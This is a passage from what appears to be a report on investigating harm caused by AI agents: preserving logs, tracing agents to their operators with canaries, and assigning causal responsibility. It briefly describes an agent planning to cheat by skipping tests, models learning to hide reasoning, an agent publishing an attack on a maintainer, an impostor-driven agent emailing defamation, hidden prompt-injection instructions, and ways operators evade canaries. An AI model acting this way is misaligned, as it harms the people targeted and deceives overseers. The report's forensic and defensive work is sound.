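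Nobody disputed the harm, but to connect it to Tesla, Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon needed to show what the car had detected and how it had reacted. The best evidence was the "collision snapshot", data that the car's Autopilot computer packaged after the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla almost immediately, that Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did.

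About two months later, a police investigator took the Autopilot computer and the car's media unit to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that contradicted it. Switching on the computer could start automatic processes, including software updates, that put the deleted snapshot at risk.

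Starting in May 2023, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data. Tesla searched its servers using two identifiers, one for the car's computer and one for the trip, found no match for either, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot of crash data. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both of the car's computer units from the police. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but the plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, strongly objected. In October he worked from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the stored data. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

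In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled on the plaintiffs' request for sanctions. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) states that Tesla had the snapshot on its servers all along. Bloom found Tesla negligent but was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence. She ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the data, but refused to decide the case against Tesla as a punishment, partly because the plaintiffs had the data three months before trial. Thadani and Siddiqui also report that a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. This testimony is hard to reconcile with an innocent mistake, but it does not establish who deleted the copy or why.

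The two sides interpreted the recovered data differently. A video made from it showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph a car covers 170 feet in under two seconds. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

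In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the award against Tesla consisted of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled separately.

Tesla asked for a new trial, arguing among other things that the evidence about its handling of the data had prejudiced the jury. That may be true, but juries don't explain their verdicts. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups backed Tesla's appeal in July 2026, and Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive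 Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct did not deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

### Unaltered records and complete records

Early in the case, Tesla produced camera footage and diagnostic logs from the crash. Something else was missing, but the plaintiffs could not prove it until they found the receipt in the car.

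Showing that a record is unaltered is the easier task. An investigator can calculate a file's hash, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. If anyone later changes even one letter of the file, the hash will no longer match. Each entry in a log can also include the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry must recalculate every later hash to hide the change. Publishing the latest hash at regular intervals lets outsiders detect even this, because the rewritten log will not match the hashes already published.

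None of this shows that the log is complete. If an agent makes ten payments and the software records nine, the nine entries can still form an unbroken chain. Numbering the entries helps, since a log that jumps from entry 118 to entry 120 is missing an entry. But a payment that never reached the recorder never received a number, so it leaves no gap in the sequence.

The difference matters most when an investigator wants to draw a conclusion from what is missing in the records. If a log contains no warning, it may be that nobody received one, or that warnings arrived by a route nobody recorded. Prosecutors have the same problem when they rely on the absence of an order in an army's archive.

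### HANSARD's recording design

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of recording what groups of AI agents do that reveals omissions as well as alterations. It assumes that the suspects produce the record. An outside attacker may have taken over an agent, an agent may behave differently because it expects an investigation, or someone who controls part of the logging may remove entries.

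HANSARD would therefore place recorders outside the agents' reach, at five points that an agent must pass through in order to act:

- when it calls the AI model
- when it uses a tool
- when it sends a message to another agent
- when it writes to memory
- when it delegates a task

The recorders are not agents, so they cannot take instructions from text that hijacks an agent. Each one keeps its signing keys in protected hardware, numbers its entries separately for each channel and chains them with hashes. It continuously publishes fingerprints of the log to a public register that accepts additions but no changes. The fingerprints reveal nothing about the contents, which a company would disclose only under legal process. A company could prove that a log was authentic without publishing its model.

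Before the system starts work, the deployer also seals and publishes a statement, which HANSARD calls a readiness profile. It lists the channels the recorders cover, the known channels they don't cover, what will be saved so that investigators can re-run events, and how long the records will last. After an incident, an investigator can tell whether evidence is missing because nobody planned to collect it or because someone lost or removed it. In Benavides, a published statement that every crash snapshot would go to a numbered archive would have made Tesla's failure to find one suspicious much sooner.

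Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that the design cannot expose cheating by an organisation that controls all the recorders. Investigators can only hope to find a contradiction between that organisation's log and somebody else's records. The Srebrenica judges had a similar safeguard when Bosnian listening stations independently wrote down the same conversation.

### HANSARD's evidence tiers

HANSARD grades evidence into four tiers and limits what an investigator may claim at each:

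| Tier | Evidence | What an investigator may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account pieced together from the trace | A hypothesis only |
| E1 | A sealed trace from one recording organisation, with proof that it is unaltered and that the recorded channels are complete | What the system recorded; advice on fixing it |
| E2 | The same, plus re-runs that test whether the harm still happens when an event or agent is removed, with a stated margin of error | That something caused the harm |
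| E3 | The same, supported by independent recorders in separate organisations | That a named person or organisation is linked to the harm |

The highest tier a finding can reach depends on what the deployer arranged beforehand. Without sealed recording, every finding stays at E0, however thorough the later investigation is. Reaching E3 requires organisations to have agreed in advance to share records. Sardianos and colleagues expect most real evidence to reach only E1, and they warn that using E1 evidence to accuse named parties can lead investigators to confidently blame the wrong one.

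By this standard, the evidence in Benavides would rate no higher than E0, because nobody had sealed the car's data. Yet it helped a jury decide between Tesla and McGee, and the receipt on the car's computer made it hard for Tesla to deny having had the snapshot. The tiers are a poor guide to what a court will accept. They are more useful for a technical report, whose readers may otherwise mistake a plausible explanation of what caused a trace for a tested one.

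Sardianos and colleagues present HANSARD as a design, without a working system or test results. They do not know whether it would be practical for companies to record all five points at full speed. If a commercial model changes version without notice, investigators may be unable to re-run events reliably, which would make E2 unachievable.

### An agent's account of its own reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Sardianos and colleagues would keep this reasoning in the record but would never treat it as showing what caused an action. They cite research that found models' explanations did not reflect what had determined their answers. An agent that expects to be investigated could also write an innocent-sounding explanation for a harmful act.

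Ezell and colleagues are more willing to use a model's written reasoning, though they accept that it can be unfaithful. In one OpenAI evaluation they describe, an agent's reasoning showed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. But the same research found that penalising a model for such thoughts during training can teach it to hide them. An investigator who relies on a model's reasoning therefore also needs to know how the developer trained it.

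The two positions are compatible if investigators treat the reasoning as a lead. When an agent writes down a plan to cheat and its tool calls then follow that plan, the tool calls support the inference that it intended to cheat. An agent's statement that it believed an invoice was genuine deserves much less weight unless the trace shows that it checked. An explanation the agent gives after the incident is weaker evidence still, because it is new text and may come from a different version of the model.

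### Record duties in the EU AI Act and the privacy objection

The EU's AI Act requires some of these records, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain that Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to reconstruct how they functioned. Providers, broadly the companies that put the systems on the market, must keep the logs under Article 19. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

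Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious incidents. If a deployer cannot reach the provider, the deployer must report the incident itself.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. Under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026, the record-keeping rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 73 covers the same high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

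The six-month minimum is short. Benavides Leon's family sued almost two years after the crash, and the first requests for the data came two years after that, long after a company that kept its logs for only the minimum period would have lawfully deleted them. The duties are also written for operators that control their own logs, but several companies may each hold part of an agent's trace.

Logging more activity and keeping the logs longer would preserve more evidence, but the logs can contain private messages, locations and account details. Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Long-term logs also attract thieves and employers who want to monitor their staff. Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller versions on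 request, which would limit who sees the data but not how much is stored.

HANSARD proposes keeping the fingerprints of logs for years and deleting their contents sooner. This protects privacy, but a log can't be reconstructed from its fingerprint, which can only authenticate a copy that somebody kept. It may be better to keep different records for different lengths of time. There is a good case for keeping the amount, recipient and approval of a payment for years, because they reveal little about anyone's private life. The case for keeping every conversation that long is much weaker.

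### Securing the hospital's records

When the hospital discovers the forgery, it needs to stop further payments without destroying evidence. It can block the agents' access to its bank account but leave their servers running until someone has copied the memory and working files. Restarting the servers first could erase the information the agents were using.

The most urgent record is the full text that the model received when it approved the invoice. A forger can hide instructions to an AI system in a document, for instance in white text, so a printed invoice may not show everything the model received. The hospital should also take dated copies of its supplier database and of the agents' payment limit, including any changes to that limit, because staff will probably start correcting both as soon as they hear about the fraud. It should hash each copy and note who has handled it.

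The software firm probably holds the trace, the standing instructions and the settings for human approval. The model's developer can say which version was in use and may have the requests, unless it had agreed with the software firm to store nothing. If the developer deletes requests after 30 days and the fraud comes to light on day 25, the hospital has five days to get them preserved. It should write to both companies immediately, identify the account and the times concerned, and ask them to suspend deletion. The AI Act would probably not help, because paying suppliers' invoices is not among the uses it lists as high-risk.

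The hospital can test whether the trace is complete by comparing it with the bank's list of payments. Suppose the bank lists 212 payments that week and the trace contains 211. Even if every hash in the trace is correct, the hospital would know that one payment went through an unrecorded route or that someone removed its entry before sealing the log. The bank's list is a good check because neither the hospital nor the software firm produced it.

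With these records, the hospital would have grey-box access. It could establish that the agents had read the forged invoice, which checks had run and what the payment limit was at the time, but not why the model had accepted the forgery. Only the developer could examine the model itself, and the hospital would have good reason to want someone independent to check the developer's answer.

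## Tracing an action to a system, an account and an owner

The hospital runs the agents that paid the forged invoice, so it knows whose they are. But someone harmed by another organisation's agent may not know which company to ask for records. In early 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an article attacking him. The article and the agent's activity on GitHub, a code-hosting site, were public, but the person or organisation running the agent was unknown.

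The operator eventually came forward but stayed anonymous. According to Shambaugh's account, which the AI Incident Database republished as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

### Why the victim's records and the vendor's do not meet

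Chocron, Gressel and colleagues call this problem agent attribution in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026). The victim has a record of the agent's actions, the accounts it used and its network traffic. The vendor (the company that hosts the model) has logs that tie each request to a customer account, but it cannot see what the agent does outside the model. The victim's records don't identify the vendor, and a vendor that receives the victim's complaint has no quick way to find the right session among all those running at the time. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the connection emerged only when two companies' separate investigations came together.

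Investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept this but argue that the work is too slow for the number of incidents agents could cause.

### Marking what the agent reads

Their solution is to put something recognisable in front of the agent and ask vendors to look for it in their logs. They call the marker a canary. The protocol has four steps:

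1. An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, receives the victim's report and plants canaries in content the agent will read.
2. The authority notes when the agent read the content, then sends the canaries and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window and counts the canaries in each.
4. The vendor draws up a ranked list of matching sessions. It can warn or suspend the account holders itself, or give the list to the authority for further investigation.

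The authority can easily plant a canary if the agent answers messages. If the agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to predict where it will go next and leave canaries there, along with something that records when the agent reads them.

The simplest canary is an unusual string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. But an operator who wants to avoid detection can remove the code by paraphrasing everything before the model receives it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use semantic canaries, properties such as a caller's mood or the apparent purpose of a web page, which can survive paraphrasing.

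Many innocent sessions will contain an angry caller, so a single property is not enough to identify anyone. The authority instead secretly draws *k* properties from a list of *n*, and the vendor reports a match if it detects at least *m* of them. The operator may know the whole list but not which properties the authority drew. With 30 properties on the list, five drawn and a threshold of three, an operator who removed 15 properties from everything the agent read would avoid a match half the time. The operator would have to remove 28 to be certain of avoiding one.

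### How often the protocol finds the right session

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on synthetic conversations, archived web pages and an agent attempting purpose-built hacking challenges. When the operator did not filter the agent's input, they recovered every reference code they had planted in the conversations and challenges. The results for semantic canaries, with five properties drawn, were more mixed:

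| Setting | Matches required | Found, no evasion | Found after paraphrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the list and changes every listed property it finds. This defeated the protocol in about four out of five conversations. But in a test with nine properties, it also doubled the length of messages and removed 28 per cent of the names and other named entities in them. That test used a different setting, so it doesn't show what an operator would lose by evading detection at the rate in the table. An operator could instead discard every input that might be marked, but in one test this meant throwing away 84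 per cent of ordinary conversations, so a scammer who did this would lose most of their potential victims.

A false-match rate of 1.5 per cent is more serious than it looks, because it would produce 1,500 innocent matches if 100,000 conversations were active in the time window. A stricter setting, which required six matches out of nine, wrongly matched only 0.2 per cent of conversations and found 79 per cent of the marked ones. That would still put about 200 innocent conversations on the list. The authority could repeat the test with new canaries and keep only the accounts that matched twice. If the errors were independent, this would leave fewer than one innocent account on average, but it would miss the right account more than a third of the time. The protocol is therefore good at narrowing a search, but a single match is poor grounds for suspending anyone.

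The figures may also overstate how well the method works. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more material to analyze, and the false-match rate for hacking was estimated from only 150 sessions. The experiments did not test the method on a vendor's live logs. Searching for reference codes should be manageable, because the vendor searches only the sessions active in the window, and search time grew in proportion to their number. For semantic canaries, the vendor must run a small classifier on every active session or briefly store some of the model's internal activity.

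The protocol fails if the agent never reads the canary, if the vendor keeps no logs, or if the operator runs the model on their own hardware. It is also harder to use once the agent has stopped. But any sufficiently long and distinctive text that the agent read can serve as a canary, so a vendor that still has the logs could search them for a sentence the victim sent before anyone planned to investigate.

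### The links from an action to an authorised person

Finding the session is only the start. To connect an action to someone who authorised it, an investigator has to prove five links:

| Link | Usual evidence | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| From action to session | Canary matches; identical requests in the victim's and vendor's logs | Choosing another session that read the same text |
| From session to model version | The vendor's record of the model that answered | Relying on a product name or the agent's own description |
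| From session to account | The access key and billing record | Blaming the holder of a stolen, shared or resold key |
| From account to person or organisation | Payment details, registration, login records | Accepting a false name or a display name |
| From person to authority given | Permissions, instructions and contracts in force that day | Assuming that valid credentials prove consent |

A canary match shows that a session read the marked text, but if the text was public, an unrelated customer's agent may have read it too. The investigator should therefore compare what the session produced with what reached the victim. If the session issued an unusual request and the victim's server received the same request a second later, the link between the session and the harm is much stronger.

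The vendor can usually tell which model version handled a session, but thousands of customers may share that model, so knowing the version does little to identify the user. If the developer has released the weights openly, anyone can run a copy, possibly without any vendor keeping a log. When an operator rotates between models from different companies, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, investigators have to repeat the search at each company.

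API keys are probably the most likely source of a false accusation. An API key is a string of characters that software sends to identify the paying customer, and it works for anyone who copies it. Suppose a thief uses a marketing firm's key to run a scam. The vendor's log will correctly show that the firm's account paid for the session, even though the thief ran it. To find out whether the firm was responsible, the investigator has to look for signs of theft, such as requests from unfamiliar network addresses or at hours when the firm's software was idle.

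As with any shared account, the log does not show who used a shared key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry survey in which 45.6 per cent of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9 per cent gave agents their own identities. When access is resold, the vendor's customer is the reseller, so the investigator needs the reseller's records to trace the action further.

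Even a confession may not connect an account to a named person. MJ Rathbun's operator posted an anonymous statement on the agent's blog, which is good evidence that the operator controlled the blog. The operator denied ordering the attack. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the article without being told to, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent, partly because the agent had worked for 59 hours without a long break and produced articles faster than a person could. These are one person's estimates, and no outsider had the operator's logs to check them.

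*Delegation Rights* (2026) explains that an agent has no independent right to act in someone's account. It has only the authority the account holder gives it. An investigator therefore has to establish what the account holder had allowed at the time, which can be much less than the agent was technically able to do.

### An impostor gives the orders

One experiment by Shapira and colleagues shows how someone could trace an agent to its owner and still blame the wrong person. The research team had deployed Ash, an agent belonging to a researcher named Chris, on a rented virtual machine. Another researcher, Natalie, changed her display name on the chat service Discord to "Chris". She told Ash that a man named Haman Harasha was threatening people and asked it to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed the accusation to its full mailing list, and worried recipients began asking about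 it within minutes.

A recipient who traced the email would find Ash's mail account and then Chris, who owned the agent but had not given the order. Natalie gave it, and the team that deployed the agent was a third party with its own decisions to explain. The best evidence against Natalie would be her Discord user ID, which stays the same when a display name changes. In an earlier test, Ash used this ID to detect an impostor in a shared channel, but it accepted the same false name in a new private channel.

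Chris may still be at fault for poor precautions, because owners can write their permanent user ID into an agent's instructions. But it would be inaccurate to accuse him of sending a defamatory message.

### The state of agent identity standards

Better identity systems could make several of these links easier to prove. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines in April 2026 and rated only one, WIMSE/SPIFFE, as ready for use. It gives each running program a short-lived certificate after checking details such as which machine it is on. The certificate helps show which program made a request, but not what the program was allowed to do.

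They rated OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give an app access to their calendar or email, as a partial solution. It works well when a user authorises one agent directly. A proposed extension would issue tokens that name the user and the agent separately, so the agent's actions would no longer appear in logs as the user's own. SAML, an older standard for signing in through a browser, fails because it was designed for a human to be present. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, lets each agent publish a signed card describing itself, but nobody independently checks the description. A more comprehensive draft at the IETF, an internet standards body, still had the placeholder "TODO Security" instead of a security analysis.

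The largest gap is in tracing delegated tasks. If a hospital's agent passes a task to a second agent, which passes it to a third, each handoff should narrow what the next agent may do. After three or four handoffs, no deployed protocol can prove which human authorised the final action. Different companies may also keep their logs in incompatible formats.

Identity checks also cannot detect a hijacked agent. If hidden text on a web page takes over an agent's instructions, the agent still presents valid credentials. Special hardware can tie a credential to a specific machine and piece of software, but that software will still run the attacker's instructions.

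### Whether agents should have to carry identification

If AI agents had identifiers, investigators could start with a name or number instead of searching for one. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that a unique identifier could link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and its deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the identifier could also be used to match reports from people harmed by the same agent on several platforms. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and considers this most worthwhile where agents make payments or contact real people.

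Identification could also expose people who have done nothing wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. Cryptography can hide what is in a credential, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that the pattern of checks still reveals when an agent was active and whom it dealt with. Investigators need to connect events over time, which privacy protections are designed to prevent.

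The people investigators most want to find are the least likely to comply with ID requirements. A fraudster can steal an ID or run an agent without one. Services could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, but this would exclude hobbyists and small organisations that cannot afford the necessary systems. Otsuka and colleagues expect some of those excluded to move to unofficial channels where nobody keeps logs, which would make tracing harder.

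These objections are strong against an ID rule for every agent but weaker against one that covers only payments. Banks already have to verify who their customers are, and an agent's ID could work like a number plate, with the issuer revealing the owner only under legal process. For ordinary browsing or conversation, the canary protocol has the advantage of not requiring innocent users to identify themselves in advance. It still allows an authority to unmask people, so Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept requests only from authorised parties, keep auditable records of those requests and review each match before acting.

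### Where the hospital's chain breaks

At the hospital, an investigator could probably prove all five links. The records the hospital secured should establish the session and the model version. The developer's account records probably name the software firm, which pays for the model, so the firm must show that the session belonged to this hospital rather than another customer. The hospital's login records identify the employee who told the agents to "clear the backlog". Whether that instruction covered a $400,000 payment depends on the permissions and staff rules in force that day.

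This chain leads to the hospital, the victim of the fraud. The forger does not appear in it because they never logged in or held an account with any of the companies. Even if the invoice contained hidden instructions that took control of the agents, the vendor's log would still list the software firm as the customer.

To find the forger, investigators need to start a second trace from the invoice, following the email account that sent it and the bank account that received the money. This trace can go wrong in the same ways. If the forger broke into a real supplier's mailbox, the email leads to the supplier, who is another victim.

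The canary protocol might help if the forger used an AI agent to write to the hospital. The police could put a reference code in a reply and ask vendors to search for it. This would fail if the forger wrote the emails by hand, ran an open model at home, or stopped reading replies once the money had arrived.

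## Working out the cause when several agents and companies contributed

Tracing shows that the agents that paid the forged invoice belonged to the hospital and ran on the software firm's account, but not which agent caused the payment or whether it would have happened anyway. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, handled the invoice. Depending on how the hospital arranged them, the same payment could have one cause, three separate causes or only a joint cause.

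### Where the but-for test fails

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an action caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the action. The test works well when a single agent pays an invoice, because the money would have stayed in the bank without that agent.

The but-for test fails when something else would have brought about the same harm. One agent may act while another stands ready to replace it, or two may act at once when either would have been enough. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so none of them counts as a cause under the test, even though the harm occurred. This can happen innocently, because engineers often add backup agents to make a system reliable, but someone could also arrange it on purpose. Sardianos and colleagues use the term "attribution laundering" for spreading a harmful act across interchangeable agents until no single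 one is a but-for cause.

### Holding other events as they were

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more flexible test, which Halpern modified in 2015. Sardianos and colleagues use the modified version, as do Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, a proposed system for auditing groups of AI agents and robots. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, an event or a set of events is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

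1. The event and the harm both happened.
2. The harm would not have happened without the event, provided that certain other events had stayed exactly as they were.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition by itself.

An investigator can choose which other events to hold fixed, but only as they actually happened. If a backup agent was idle, the investigator may keep it idle while imagining that the agent that acted had not, but if the backup was also paying the invoice, the investigator may not treat it as idle.

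This freedom to choose can produce odd results. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee and an assassin who sees this and adds poison. The assassin would not have used the poison without the antidote, so the victim was never in danger. But if an investigator holds the poisoning fixed and removes the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival.

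The problem is practical because AI agents also react to what other agents have done. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that takes account of what each agent knew when it acted. They tested the usual definitions on a simulated card game in which the agents took 12 actions in total. In most games, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition did not account for how the agents decided on at least two of those actions. Correcting this and a related fault changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 per cent in total, depending on the method.

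### Measures of each agent's contribution

Several measures try to express how much each agent mattered. Two of them start from v, the drop in the probability of harm when an investigator removes one or more agents and lets the others react:

v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm without X)

If the payment was certain with agent A and has a 30 per cent chance without it, v(A) is 0.7.

Sardianos and colleagues use v to calculate a **synergy residual**, ρ, which compares removing all the agents together with removing them one at a time:

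ρ = (v(all) − Σ v(each)) / v(all)

A ρ near 1 means that the agents produced the harm together and none was decisive alone. Laundering therefore raises ρ, which makes the laundering easier to notice. A ρ of 0 or less means that the effects of removing each agent separately add up to at least the effect of removing them all.

The **Shapley value**, which comes from game theory, divides v(all) among the agents. An investigator imagines removing the agents one by one in every possible order, notes how far the probability of harm falls when each agent goes, and takes the average. For agent i in a group of n, the formula is:

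φ(i) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other agents, and s is the number of agents in S. The shares always add up to v(all).

An event's **degree of responsibility** for a harm, which Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004, is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other events that would have to change before the harm depended on that event. If a committee approves something by 11 votes to 0, five members would have to switch sides before any other member's vote decided the outcome, so each member's degree is 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each member of the majority has a degree of 1. These degrees are not shares, so they need not add up to 1.

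### One agent pays while two stand by

Suppose agent A pays the forged invoice, while B and C are idle but would have paid it if A had not. Removing any one agent doesn't prevent the payment, because a backup pays if A is removed and A still pays if B or C is removed, so each v is 0. Removing all three prevents the payment, so v(all) is 1 and ρ is (1 − 0)/1 = 1.

The Shapley value is one third for each agent. The three agents can be removed in six orders, only the last removal prevents the payment, and each agent is last in two of the six. B and C get the same share as A although they did nothing. An agent's Shapley value is zero only if removing it never makes a difference, and removing a backup prevents the payment once the other two agents are gone. These shares may help the hospital redesign its system, but they do not describe what happened on the day.

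The modified Halpern-Pearl definition identifies the payer, A, as the cause. If the investigator holds B and C idle, as they actually were, removing A prevents the payment. Removing B or C never prevents it, whatever the investigator holds fixed.

A's degree of responsibility depends on which events the investigator counts. Chockler and Halpern count only the events that would have to change. B and C were already idle, so this count, k, is 0 and A's degree is 1. Du and Chen also count the events held fixed, which would reduce A's degree to 1/3 here. Sardianos and colleagues report the number of agents held fixed, here two, without converting it into a degree. An investigator who reports a degree of responsibility should say which count they used.

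### Reading, approving and paying in series

Now suppose A reads the invoice, B approves it and C pays it, with no backups. Removing any one of them prevents the payment, so each v is 1 and each agent is a but-for cause. The residual is (1 − 3)/1 = −2, which is negative because the three separate effects add up to 3, although there was only one payment to prevent.

The Shapley value is again one third for each agent, because the first agent to leave prevents the payment and each agent leaves first in two of the six possible orders. Each agent's degree of responsibility is 1. Both figures describe the same facts, but a lawyer for the software firm might prefer to quote the one third, and a lawyer for the hospital might prefer the 1.

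### All three release the payment

Finally, suppose all three agents send the bank a release and the bank needs only one. Each v is 0, ρ is 1 and each Shapley value is one third, the same as when A paid and the others stood by.

The modified Halpern-Pearl definition gives a different result because the investigator can hold B and C only to what they actually did, which was release the payment. Removing A therefore doesn't prevent the payment, and neither does removing any two agents. Only the three together are a cause. Each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/3, because the other two would have to change before its own release made a difference.

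An investigator who tested only one agent at a time would find no cause. Sardianos and colleagues would report this as "no cause found" within the limits of the search, never as an exoneration.

| Measure | One pays, two stand by | Reading, approving, paying | All three release |
|---|---|---|---|
| v for each agent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ρ | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
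| Degree of responsibility (Chockler and Halpern's count) | 1 for the payer, 0 for the others | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| Cause under the modified definition | The payer | Each agent | Only the three together |

Changing the order of decisions can sometimes make an individual responsible again. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) gives an example in which three factories can kill the fish in nearby lakes. If they decide at once, no single factory could have prevented the harm. If they decide in turn, sometimes one of them could have prevented it, but some sequences of decisions still leave nobody responsible.

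These three arrangements are unusually symmetrical, which makes the Shapley value look worse than it often is. *FunnelAudit* (2026) compares a Shapley measure with incident-by-incident responsibility in recommender systems. When the system had included an item, the component with the highest Shapley score was responsible for the inclusion in 96 to 100 per cent of incidents. But the measure averages over situations that did not occur, so it cannot establish who was responsible in a particular incident.

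The residual, ρ, can fail to show redundancy between agents. If agent A reads the invoice and either B or C can pay it, v is 1 for A and 0 for both B and C, so ρ is 0, the same as if a single agent had acted alone. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how ρ behaves in such mixed cases or established what counts as a high value. Ordinary backups also raise ρ, so a high value is not evidence that anyone meant to hide.

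### Repeating the run with one element removed

All of these measures require an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. An investigator can sometimes get one by replay, which means repeating a recorded run with one element removed or changed. The investigator restores the original text, settings and tool results, makes the change, and lets the agents redo every later decision. The replay uses recorded or simulated tool results instead of the real tools, so replaying the hospital's run would not send any money. Models can give different answers to the same input, so the investigator has to repeat the run many times and compare how often the harm occurs with and without the change.

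*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies this method to the individual steps of one agent. In its example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moved the money, but it only carried out the decision the agent had made one step earlier.

Shah's software can make five kinds of change at any step: let the model decide again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit what the agent had read, or swap in another model. Letting the model decide again at an early step also changes every later step, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still makes a statistically clear difference to the outcome.

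Shah tested the software on artificial cases with known causes. In a case with three steps, it correctly identified the pivotal one. In another case, the failure was certain if two steps both went wrong, and a third step was irrelevant. The total effect was 0.91, so an even split would give the two steps 0.455 each. The software estimated their Shapley values at 0.44 and 0.45, and the third step's at about 0. Testing one step at a time overstated the total, because each of the two steps looked fully responsible. These results show that the calculation works when the causes are simple and known, but not how accurate it is on real failures, where several steps may interact and nobody knows the right answer.

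A less demanding alternative is to have a language model read the log and identify the agent at fault. On Who&When, a benchmark of failures in groups of agents, the best such method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in about 14 per cent. Language models may also base their judgements on the wrong factors. *Actual or counterfactual?* reports that ten models assigned responsibility for joint tasks mainly by how much force each participant used, whereas people considered effort. Du and Chen gave language models simulated accidents for which nobody was responsible, and the models blamed someone every time, even when the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

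Du and Chen's own system combines replay with a record of each agent's duties. They tested it on groups of agents solving school maths problems and measured how far each method's assignment of responsibility was from the correct one. The average error was 0.159 for their system, 0.223 for Shapley values and 0.589 for a language model reading the log. The comparison favours their system because they calculated the correct answers from the agents' duties and Chockler and Halpern's measure, both of which the system also uses. Replay does seem to matter, though, because on 184 Who&When logs that nobody could re-run, a reduced version of the system named the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the language models did.

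### When a replay is invalid

A replay is evidence about the incident only if it recreates the system that caused the harm. If the developer has updated the model since the incident, a replay shows how the new version behaves. Providers of closed services can make such updates without notice. Sardianos and colleagues think investigators who cannot rule out an update should make no causal claim, because a precise-looking estimate would be meaningless.

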